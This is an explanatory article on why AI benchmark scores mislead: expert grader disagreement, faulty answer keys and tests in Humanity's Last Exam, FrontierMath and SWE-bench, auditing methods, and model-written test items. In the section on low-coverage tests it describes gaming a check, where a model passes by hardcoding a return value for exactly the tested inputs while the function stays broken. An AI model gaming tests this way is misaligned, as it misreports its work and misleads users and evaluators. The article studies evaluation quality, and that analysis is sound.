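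Here the psychiatrists' personal standards mattered a great deal. One of them gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5 for clarity about the limits of AI, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the strict rater wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, while the lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. Adding more raters would not make these two agree. A narrower criterion, such as "tells the user that it is an AI", probably would, but then the rubric's writer would have chosen the standard for them. HealthBench's narrow criteria may partly explain why differences in its physicians' strictness mattered so little. Jafari and colleagues also chose psychiatrists with different outlooks, so three typical psychiatrists might have differed less.

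### What 71% agreement means for two close models

For GDPval, in which professionals compare a model's work with another professional's, Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts agreed 71% of the time. Two graders count as agreeing fully if they prefer the same piece of work, and as half agreeing if only one of them calls it a tie. They say they give no kappa because their scores are ordered (loss, tie, win). That is a weak reason, because Krippendorff's alpha has a version for ordered scores, which Haldar and colleagues used for news summaries. If the model and the human each won half the time, with no ties, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be about 0.42.

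*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found nearly the same result for 5,651 pairs of research reports, each judged by three experts. Raw agreement was 71.4%, with a kappa of 0.43. Agreement was higher on law and regulation (0.50) than on the arts (0.35).

A grader can agree with experts more than 71% of the time, the rate at which two experts agree with each other, although *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* calls its own figure "a practical upper bound". Suppose that on every task 82% of experts would prefer one piece of work and 18% the other. Two experts picked at random then agree 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 71% of the time. But a grader who always picks the work most experts prefer agrees with a random expert 82% of the time, and with the majority of three experts 91% of the time. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) likewise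 warns against comparing a model's agreement with a majority vote to one person's agreement with another.

Random disagreement between experts makes the gap between two models of similar quality look smaller. Under the same 82–18 split, suppose most experts would prefer model A's work to the human's on 55% of tasks and model B's on 45%. Individual graders would give the models win rates of 53.2% and 46.8%, so a ten-point lead would shrink to 6.4 points. The lead would still show with enough tasks and graders, but small studies have too few. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts' ratings of the same output differed by 0.67 points on average, while the two systems under comparison differed by 0.39.

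More data does not settle disagreements between experts who value different things. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 did best on accuracy. Two panels may therefore rank these models differently if one cares more about layout and the other checks the calculations. Thousands more tasks would only make each panel more certain of its own ranking. A lead of a few points is weak evidence that one model is better unless it holds with different graders.

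### What to do about contested labels

The usual approach is to force a consensus. Philipp and colleagues had two physicians grade most of their answers, brought in another when the two disagreed, and took the majority grade. This works well against careless mistakes, since two attentive graders outvote one who misread the answer. But the final label doesn't show whether the vote was 2–1 or 3–0, and *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out that these mean very different things. Averaging can misrepresent experts who hold different standards. If one psychiatrist gives a 4 and another a 2, the average is a 3, which neither of them believes is right.

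Others would **keep the whole distribution of labels** and score a model against that. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* argues that variation in human values is worth preserving for its own sake. The main objection is cost. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that researchers usually collect three to five ratings per item. Their simulations on safety ratings of chatbot conversations often needed 40 to 100, even to detect a model after 30% of its responses had been randomly altered. If a judgement takes a specialist five minutes at $100 an hour, grading 300 items costs $5,000 with two graders per item and $100,000 with 40.

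Pandita and colleagues also found that ignoring raters' habits makes results look more certain than they are. For toxic comments, where the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch, the number of ratings needed to detect a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 when the simulation kept each batch's raters together. All the ratings concerned safety or offensiveness, so the numbers may be lower for technical questions.

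Researchers give conflicting advice on how to spend a fixed budget. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) recommends fewer items with many ratings each, up to 100. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Their different purposes probably explain much of the disagreement. Using more items can work well if the goal is only to rank models, but one or two ratings per item cannot show how opinion on that item is distributed.

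Lu and colleagues offer a cheaper compromise for finance. They check the balance sheet with code and accept a discount rate if it falls within the range that professionals use. Senior analysts averaged 88.3 points, junior analysts 66.0 and students 43.2, so scores still rose with experience even though the test accepted a range. However, those totals include the checks done by code, and a generous range can let through a rate that is common in the industry but wrong for the company. Any distribution of labels also preserves mistakes along with opinions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a task has one shared answer or several valid ones. Builders could at least use it to judge when a majority vote is safe.

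Another option is to **drop contested items**. This leaves a cleaner test but an easier and less realistic one. Rikhye et al. (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, compared an image model with dermatologists, counting an answer as right if the correct condition was among the top three guesses. In one of their two datasets, the panel that set the reference diagnosis agreed unanimously on only about 30% of the cases:

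| Panel | Model | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 82% | 92% |
| Two of three agreed | 75% | 75% |
| All disagreed | 63% | 62% |

Keeping only the unanimous cases would inflate the model's score and discard most of the difficult cases. But the dermatologists' ten-point lead disappears on contested cases, so a test made up mostly of those would make the model appear to have reached expert level. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes this effect and recommends reporting results separately by how far the experts agreed. This keeps the contested items without obscuring the comparison between the model and the experts, though it requires several labels per item.

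The HealthBench results favour a fourth approach, **supplying the missing context**. Graders may disagree about answers to "Is coffee good for you?" because they imagine different people asking. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) added details to such questions, for instance that the user has high blood pressure. When both the models and the human graders received these details, agreement rose by 3 to 9 points across three pairs of models, although only the largest rise was statistically significant. The preferred model also changed in two of the three pairs. For example, graders preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40% without context, but preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33% with it.

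These graders were crowd workers, not specialists. When only they saw the context, they still preferred the same model in both pairs. The order flipped only when the models saw the context too, so the new test measured how well a model uses information that many real users never give. GPT-5's results on GDPval likewise fell when OpenAI shortened the requests. Adding the missing details to every question makes grades more consistent, but the benchmark then no longer tests whether a model notices that something is missing. Benchmark builders can still test this by leaving some questions incomplete and giving points for asking about the gaps, as the Chinese legal benchmark PLawBench does.

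## Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

A question in *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements, and asks where in the brain the damage is. The original answer key gave the reticular formation. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected it to the midbrain, where the nerve begins. The original answer was an anatomical error, not a judgement on which experts could reasonably differ, such as the choice of a discount rate. Audits of four prominent benchmarks suggest that between 15% and 42% of their items had a faulty question, key or test. Scores rose where auditors repaired the items and retested models.

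### Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025, using its own agent and independent experts. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research supported about half of the official answers and contradicted about 30%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at 29%, or about 93 questions. In one of them, the model must name the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever existed, and that chemists expect it to be a solid.

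The exam's organisers then ran their own review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. Several experts looked at each question, and its author could reply. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that the reviewers disagreed with the key on about 18% of the questions. The rate would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to count a question as faulty. The counting rule may therefore explain most of the gap between 18% and 29%.

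The organisers have a reasonable case for requiring more than one objection. Several times, one reviewer knew of an old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. Some answers also come from contributors' own experiments, so a literature search would not confirm them. But the contributors who replied to the reviewers had won prizes or authorship with these questions, and an answer that only its contributor can confirm makes a poor key. FutureHouse had an interest too, since it had tested its agents on the exam and wrong keys would excuse their failures. The true error rate for these subjects is probably between the two figures.

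To estimate the error rate across the whole exam, the organisers had students from leading US universities solve a sample of 200 questions in full. Organisers, authors and students discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The organisers then removed or revised questions similar to those found faulty and repeated the audit on 200 new ones, which gave an estimated error rate of 15.4%. Because the sample was small, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, so between 250 and 500 of the 2,500 public questions could be faulty.

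Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba on its Qwen models, checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, answer and explanation separately, several leading models tried each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. If an item looked fixable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models sometimes generated others, and the in-house experts chose between them. They confirmed 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain.

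More than 27% of the exam is sound, because many of the revisions changed only the explanation, which plays no part in grading. The share of items with a changed question or answer can be estimated from model scores, since a model's gain on the whole exam should equal its gain on those items multiplied by their share of the exam. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the changed items, so their share is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the results, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. If 26% holds for the full exam, about 650 of the revisions changed the question or the answer and about 490 changed only the explanation.

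The uncertain items are not necessarily wrong either. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check an answer objectively. They put doubtful items in engineering, the humanities and miscellaneous subjects straight into the uncertain group. These fields make up 22% of the exam, or about 550 questions.

About 90% of the faulty answers were plainly incorrect, and the rest were ambiguous, incomplete or badly formatted. After the repairs, six of the seven models gained between 7 and 10 points on the whole exam, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5. A gain of 11.5 points requires a different grade on at least 11.5% of the items. If the repairs are right, at least that share of the exam had faults that affect scoring, and the organisers' 15.4% is a credible estimate of the full share. The 26% would include corrections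 that made little difference to any model's grade.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the model submits a short program that returns the answer, often a single integer. This format makes grading exact, but if the problem's writer overlooks even one case in a long derivation, the answer key is wrong even though the question still looks sound.

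Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the repaired version, which Epoch released in June 2026:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch removed more than a third of the affected problems in the hardest tier, compared with 4% in the other tiers. Perhaps research-level problems are harder to fix once their argument fails.

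Mathematicians had already checked these problems. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, each went through blind peer review, and an earlier second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions. Even if these errors were in eight different problems, the error rate would be 23%, about half of what Epoch eventually found. Reviewers may well have confirmed that an argument looked right without redoing all of it. The 2026 audit started with AI models, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that May that the models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of these flags were valid, but completed a human review before publishing new scores.

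### Faulty tests in programming benchmarks

In programming benchmarks, the answer key is a set of tests, which can be wrong in more ways than a number can. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) re-examined the benchmark's 500 problems, each of which three developers had screened in 2024. OpenAI ran its model o3 on the problems 64 times and selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each of these, and another team checked every fault they reported.

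Reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems they re-examined (59.4%). That is 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because nobody re-examined the other 362.

The most common fault, in 49 problems, was an **over-strict test**, which rejects working solutions because they differ from the original in some detail. For example, users of the Python tool pylint asked for its diagrams to show the type information written in the code. The developer who added this wrote a new function called `get_annotation` for part of the work, and the hidden tests import that function by name. Models aren't given that name, and if a correct solution doesn't use it, the tests crash before checking the diagrams.

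Another 26 problems had an **underspecified prompt**, meaning that the tests covered behaviour the description left out. For example, one set of changes to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs in the function `nthroot_mod`, but the benchmark's description mentions only one, a missing solution of zero. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven problems had assorted faults.

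A **low-coverage test**, by contrast, lets a bad solution through. The SymPy report includes an example in which the function should find zero but does not. If the hidden test checked only that example, a model could pass by adding a line that returns zero for exactly those inputs, leaving the function broken for all others.

The 2024 screening rejected 68.3% of the problems it examined but still let these faults through. If at least 16.4% of the problems it kept were faulty, those made up at least 5% of the original sample. The screeners therefore caught at most 93% of the faulty problems, and fewer if some of the problems they rejected were sound. Even a 93% catch rate would leave about a sixth of the finished set faulty, because so many of the original problems were faulty.

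OpenAI at first recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks drawn from software projects in a similar way, but it withdrew the advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher then made the final judgement. This found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

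The engineers formed their own view of a task before reading the filter's analysis, but they could consult it before choosing a label, so the two counts are not fully independent. The counts differed most for low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Agents may find it easier to explain why a test rejected a plausible solution than to imagine a bad solution that would pass.

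### How a model can score 80% when 30% of tasks are broken

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were impossible, no model could have scored more than about 70%. The total score is

score = (1 − *b*) × *s* + *b* × *q*

where *b* is the share of broken tasks, *s* the pass rate on sound tasks and *q* the pass rate on broken ones. With *b* at 30% and a perfect record on the sound tasks, a score of 80.3% requires a *q* of 34%. If the model passes 90% of the sound tasks, it must also pass 58% of the broken ones.

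Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, but probably not all. A score of 80.3% means the model passed about 587 tasks. The engineers judged 482 tasks sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. But the engineers gave low coverage as the main fault in only about 69 tasks overall. The agents found fewer broken tasks, but the gap is similar. By their count, the model passed at least 56 broken tasks, while about 30 tasks had low coverage as the main fault.

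Models must therefore also pass tests that are over-strict or that check unstated requirements. A capable model can sometimes guess an unstated function name from the names of similar functions in the project. It may also have seen the original fix in its training data, as OpenAI found for some SWE-bench Verified problems. Unfair tests still reject some correct solutions and weak tests accept some wrong ones, so nobody can tell from the 80.3% alone whether it is too high or too low.

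### Why hard benchmarks collect bad keys

As the invented example of 1,000 submitted questions showed, keeping only items that models fail raises the share of bad keys. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose 5% of the submitted items have bad keys, and a model fails 20% of the sound items and 95% of the bad ones (it occasionally makes the same mistake as the writer). The share of bad keys among the failed items is then

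(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.0475 / 0.2375 = 20%

That is four times the original rate. If a stronger model fails only 10% of the correctly keyed items, a third of the kept items have wrong answer keys, and if it fails only 5%, half do.

*Humanity's Last Exam* fits this pattern. About 19% of its contributors' attempts got past the models. If 3% of all attempts had bad keys, and 95% of those got past the models, then 0.03 × 0.95 / 0.19, or 15%, of the questions that went on to review would have had bad keys. This happens to match the organisers' estimate for the finished exam. The calculation is rough, since contributors often tried several versions of a question and the later reviews removed some errors, but it shows that the contributors need not have been careless.

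The same arithmetic applies when an auditor looks only at failures. In SWE-bench Verified, 59.4% of the 138 audited problems were faulty, but these were all problems that o3 struggled with. If the other 362 had no faults, o3 struggled with all 82 faulty problems but only 56 of the 418 sound ones, or 13%. Auditing failures is useful when the budget is limited, because checking 138 problems finds most of the faults that make models fail. But the 59.4% is a poor guide to the fault rate of the whole benchmark, which the audit shows only to be at least 16.4%.

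### How auditors find errors

**Expert re-review** is the obvious method, but experts disagree about errors as they do about grades. In the organisers' review of biology, chemistry and health questions, 25% drew at least one objection and were flagged, and 18% of all the questions were still judged faulty after discussion. If every question judged faulty had first been flagged, 72% of the flags were correct. This share is the method's *precision*.

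**Language models** can do the first pass of an audit. *Every benchmark is broken* describes a small audit in which Claude Opus 4.5 read each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, then rated the test coverage from 1 to 5. It gave 15 tasks a low rating, and the human auditor judged two of these false alarms, for a precision of 87%. The lowest rating went to a task in which a model has to recover lost changes to a website. Claude found that the updated files were already where the model was supposed to put them.

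Having a model screen tasks first mainly saves experts' time. Having five engineers review each of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro would have taken 3,655 reviews, but the filter reduced this to 1,430. However, nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks as closely, so both of OpenAI's counts omit any faults in them.

**Response patterns** can reveal errors without anyone reading the questions. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, treats the chance of a correct response as a function of the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. In a common version,

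P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty on the same scale. The *discrimination*, *a*, measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. For an item with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, a strong model (*θ* = 1) has an 82% chance of being marked correct and a weak one (*θ* = −1) has an 18% chance. With *a* = −1.5 these chances are reversed. A negative *a* suggests a wrong answer key, since strong models would answer correctly and be marked wrong, while some weak models would make the same mistake as the item's writer and be marked correct.

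The Stanford AI Lab tested simpler statistics based on the same idea, such as the correlation between getting an item right and doing well on the rest of the test. If one ability explains the scores and the answers are otherwise independent, these correlations should not be negative. The researchers applied the statistics to nine benchmarks, and experts checked the 50 most suspicious items in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 flagged items (84%) were faulty. In a Thai exam, a native speaker found that text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three, which changed the meaning of some questions.

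The same researchers had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 items of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its flags had a precision of 98%. The task was easy, so this figure doesn't show that o1 is better than an expert at finding faults. About 30 of the items were faulty, and in 28 of those the grading program was at fault; it might reject "$4.00" because the key was "4". Only about one item had a wrong key. Spotting such a mismatch in school arithmetic is much easier for o1 than finding an error in graduate-level chemistry.

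| Method | What it checked | Precision | Who judged the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert's objection | Biology, chemistry and health questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* | 72% | Several reviewers, after the author's reply |
| Automated filter | SWE-Bench Pro, 286 flags | 70% | AI agents and a researcher |
| The same filter | SWE-Bench Pro, 286 flags | 87% | Five engineers per task |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Test coverage, 15 flags | 87% | One person |
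| Response patterns | Nine benchmarks, 50 flags each | Up to 84% | Experts |
| OpenAI's o1 | GSM8K, first 100 items | 98% | Human inspection |

Precision does not measure how many errors a method misses. GSM8K is one of the few datasets where this can be checked, because people had already identified 88 faulty items among 997. Each statistic flagged many of these at first but few new ones after that, and different statistics flagged different faults, so no single statistic was enough.

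Response patterns have a more basic weakness on the hardest tests, because an item that every model fails leaves no pattern to analyse. When builders keep only items that models fail, these statistics are almost useless until some models begin to succeed.

Zhai and colleagues suggest using models' stated confidence as another clue. On items with a faulty question, average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after the repair. This change is too small to identify individual faults reliably, but it might help to decide which items to check first.

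### Whether corrections push scores too high

An auditor who checks only failures can find correct responses that the test rejected, but not wrong responses that it accepted. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 tasks, but the tests reject 8 of its correct solutions and accept 4 incorrect ones, so it scores 66. An auditor reviews the 34 failures, finds the 8 unfair rejections and raises the score to 74, which is 4 points too high and as far from the true score as the original 66.

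The SWE-bench Verified audit had this bias by design. The 138 problems would not have included any that o3 always passed because of a weak test, and the audit's list of common faults leaves out low test coverage. The SWE-Bench Pro audit screened every task and found low coverage in 4% to 9% of them, so the omission probably matters.

An auditor can avoid part of the problem by dropping every faulty item, whether the model passed or failed it. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in early 2026 was 80.9%, or about 404 problems. If that model had failed all 82 faulty problems, its score on the other 418 would be 97%. If it had passed 31 of the faulty ones, removing those passes would lower that score to 89%. 31 is a realistic number because OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible.

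Zhai and colleagues and Epoch AI examined every item instead of only the failures, so their results do not have this bias. But both used models to help find errors, and Zhai and colleagues also used them to propose new answers. If an expert is unsure and several models agree, the expert may adopt their answer, and similar models then get credit for giving it.

The results from *Humanity's Last Exam* give some grounds for this worry. The last column below is calculated from the published scores, assuming that 26% of the items had a changed question or answer:

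| Model | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Changed items, after | Other items (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 52% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30% | 38% | 48% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 47% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 43% | 24% |

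All seven models do better on the repaired items than on the others, and the weaker models do much better. Many of the repaired questions may be easier, because a question with a wrong key did not have to be hard to get past the original filter. The other items also include the uncertain ones, some of which still have bad keys. If the experts had just copied the models' answers, the models would probably score far above 50% on the repaired items. Most of the corrections are therefore probably right, but the 7 to 10 points could include some bias. Experts could measure this bias by solving a sample of repaired questions without seeing any model's answer.

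Understated scores are a concern as well as inflated ones. OpenAI uses coding benchmarks in deciding whether a model is safe to release, and could underestimate a dangerous ability if the model's score is too low.

### Whether rankings change

The seven models ranked in the same order on the repaired exam, except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max were no longer tied. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that rankings on FrontierMath also stayed similar after its repair, although all scores rose. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

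On GSM8K, by contrast, DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score of the models the Stanford researchers compared, and moved up to second place once they corrected the test. Most leading models score close together on this easy test, so a model can drop many places if the grading program wrongly rejects a few of its answers. Formatting faults also affect models unequally, because one model may habitually write "$4.00" where another writes "4".

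Repairing a test can reverse the order of two models only if the lower-scoring model's gain exceeds the other's by more than the gap between them. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, the smallest gain was 7.8 points and the largest was 11.5, a difference of 3.7. Models further apart than that stayed in order, and closer models happened to gain similar amounts. On the unrepaired exam, a lead of less than about 4 points could be due entirely to faulty items, even before allowing for the margin of error.

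## Test items written by language models

By the estimates above, a GDPval task took professionals at least nine hours, whereas a language model can write a test item in seconds for less than a dollar. The model usually starts from existing material, such as a document, a human-written item or a job description.

### Questions from documents

Suppose a hospital wants to know which model best understands its new dosing guideline. No public test covers that guideline, but a tool called YourBench can produce one from the file. Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025), in *YourBench*, describe how it works:

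1. Software converts the file to plain text, and a model describes any pictures in words.
2. The software splits the text into passages, starting a new one where the subject changes or the passage gets too long. It also joins passages from different parts of the document, so that some questions need facts from more than one place.
3. One model summarises the whole document. Several models from different developers then read each passage alongside the summary and write questions and answers, copying out the words that support each answer.
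4. A program compares these quotations with the passage and discards any question whose quotations match it by 85% or less on average.
5. Another program groups questions that mean nearly the same thing and keeps one from each group. That question's weight in the final score depends on how many were in its group.

The fourth step catches invented quotations, but not misreadings of real ones. A model could quote the syrup's strength correctly as 120 mg per 5 ml and still give the dose as 2.5 ml. The weights in the last step reflect how often models write questions about a fact, which may have little to do with how much the fact matters to a nurse.

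Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, add a step to spread the questions across a document's topics. A model first lists the topics in each section that would make difficult questions for an expert. It then writes one question per topic, with an answer and a justification. The justification is not included in the test and serves only to make the model less likely to write a wrong answer. A US government policy paper on AI yielded 235 questions. With GPT-4.1, the most expensive model they used, writing a test and running it cost about $16.

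### Variants of human-written items

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate two reading tests that crowd workers had written. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities in a text. Both contain sets of near-identical items with different answers. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car. In the edited version, the guitar burns too. The correct answer to whether he could play his guitar afterwards changes from "yes" to "no", but a model that reacts to single words will probably give the same answer twice. Scoring for both tests therefore also includes *consistency*, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right.

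GPT-4 Turbo did badly with the crowd workers' instructions, so Gill and colleagues broke the work into small steps. To change what a sentence negates, the model first identified what was being negated and wrote a question with that as the answer. It then rewrote the sentence so that the answer changed but the negating words stayed, and fitted the new sentence into the passage. For new questions, the model wrote eight candidates per passage. Further model calls checked each candidate against the guidelines, for example whether it needed outside knowledge, and the first to pass every check went into the test.

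One of the researchers read the output after each round of changes to the prompts, 1,347 questions and edits in all, so much of the human work had moved from writing to reviewing. This work had to be done separately for each test, because asking for a list of reasoning types improved the DROP questions but made the CondaQA questions much worse. Small checks also made the questions look better than they were. The final DROP prompt produced 16 valid questions out of 16, but only 88.7% were valid in a sample of 100. The lower figure is unsurprising, because the Wilson interval for 16 out of 16 extends down to 81%.

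### A simulated worker who needs help

Wan and colleagues wanted to test models on work from every occupation in the United States. They first searched 4.5 million real conversations with chatbots, but found 50 or more suitable requests for only 143 of the 2,087 work activities in the government's classification. When they asked a model to make up requests for the others, it mostly rephrased the job description. They got better results from an imaginary interview:

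1. GPT-5-mini invents a worker, with an employer, a job title and a number of years' experience, and plays that role.
2. An interviewer asks the worker for a message to a chatbot that saved 90–100% of the time a certain task takes.
3. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, checks that someone in this job would really do what the message describes, and that the message contains everything needed to answer it.
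4. If the message fails, the interviewer asks for one that saved less time, and continues until a message passes. If none does, the process starts again.

Starting high matters because a message that gets a whole task done is long and demanding, while one that saves 1% of the time is trivial. The process stops at the first message GPT-5.2 accepts, so the test's difficulty depends largely on what that model judges to be realistic and answerable.

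Wan and colleagues produced at least 50 requests for each of 43 occupations for under $1,000, or less than 50 cents per request. They estimate that GDPval cost over $500,000, but that sum also covered the finished work that experts supplied for each task. The simulated worker supplies only a request, and a model grades each response by comparing it with one from OpenAI's o3-mini. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are better. Those tasks also test abilities such as using tools and searching the web, and they ask for a finished product, such as a legal brief, where the synthetic requests might ask only for some of the research behind it.

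### How many of the items are sound

| Items | Number checked | Checked by | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| YourBench questions on recent documents | 2,000 | Three trained annotators each | about 85% |
| Majurski and Matuszek's textbook questions | 120 | The researchers | 92.5% |
| Gill and colleagues' CondaQA questions | 114 | One researcher | 72.8% |
| Gill and colleagues' DROP questions | 100 | One researcher | 88.7% |

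These rates look similar to the roughly 15% to 42% of items that audits found faulty in *Humanity's Last Exam* and FrontierMath, but questions about a Wikipedia passage are far easier to write correctly than research mathematics problems. The checkers also applied different standards. YourBench's annotators judged whether a question was clear, sensible and answerable from the passage, which does not guarantee that the answer key is correct.

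Majurski and Matuszek checked the answers, perhaps too strictly. For a question about the protective film on stainless steel, they marked the answer key, "chromium oxide", as wrong because the textbook mentions only an oxide layer formed when chromium corrodes. A chemist would accept that answer. The question was still faulty, because it asked what "the text" said about the film and the tested model is not given the text.

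A model can also achieve a high validity rate by asking only safe, routine questions. In YourBench, 96% of o3-mini's questions were valid, the highest rate of any model, but they were the least varied. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the most varied questions, and 81% of them were valid. A test builder who chose a model by validity alone would get a test with mostly valid questions that cover little of the document.

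Questions about a model's character are harder to check, because no document contains the answer. A 2024 audit examined 24,500 multiple-choice questions that Anthropic published in 2022, covering 16 traits such as a desire for power. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and an early Anthropic model wrote the rest, with crowd workers checking samples. Some of the model's questions had no question text, and some appeared more than ten times. A few answer options carried the label "CORRECT". The answer keys for the questions on desire for power and desire for wealth were reversed.

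Claude 3 Haiku gave power-seeking answers to 25% of the human-written questions about power and 88% of the model-written ones. A reversed answer key alone could produce a gap like this, since a model that chose the power-seeking option 12% of the time would be recorded at 88%. But scores on the two sets also differed for most other traits, by an average of 23 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5.

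The audit also found confusing or irrelevant items among the human-written questions, so it did not show that they were a better standard. An automatic grader gave the human-written questions an average of 7.2 out of 10, against 8.1 for the model-written ones, though its scores may reflect a bias towards a model's style. When the auditors had a 2024 model write new questions, the gap in responses shrank to 2–3 points, but only after they told it which topics the human writers had covered. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from a weak question-writing model and a different choice of topics. The smaller gap shows that the new questions resemble the human-written ones, but not that either set measures a desire for power.

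### Why synthetic items tend to be easier

Gill and colleagues gave five models the human-written and synthetic versions of both tests. To make the comparison fair to the synthetic versions, they kept only questions that a researcher had judged valid and that at least two of three people answered the same way.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, synthetic | DROP, human | DROP, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
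| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model did better on the synthetic versions, by 17 to 24 points on DROP. Gill and colleagues suggest that the model's questions lack the creativity of the human ones. Scores may also be higher partly because the synthetic tests have fewer faults, as with the repaired benchmarks in the previous section. When 16 language researchers compared the two versions without knowing which was which, they judged 65% of the synthetic CondaQA questions valid but only 58% of the human ones. This explanation fits DROP less well, because the researchers found its two sets of questions about equally valid (81% and 78%), yet its scores rose most.

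Filtering probably accounts for part of it too. *Humanity's Last Exam* kept the questions that models got wrong, which raised the share of wrong answer keys, whereas the checks described here lower it by keeping the items that a model approves. Suppose a model writes 600 easy sound items, 300 hard sound items and 100 faulty ones. The checking model approves 95% of the easy items, 10% of the faulty ones and half of the hard ones, because it cannot confirm the rest. That leaves 570 easy items, 150 hard ones and 10 faulty ones. The share of faulty items falls from 10% to 1.4%, but the share of hard ones also falls, from 30% to 21%.

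Majurski and Matuszek found another cause. They told models to make each question understandable without the document, and some models included so much detail that they revealed the answer. GPT-4.1-mini wrote such long questions that every tested model scored close to 100%. Length alone cannot explain the high scores, though, because the human-written questions in CondaQA were longer than the synthetic ones.

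### What a preserved ranking proves

An easier test could still be useful if it put models in the right order. The main evidence offered for synthetic tests is therefore their *rank correlation* with human-written ones, usually Spearman's:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

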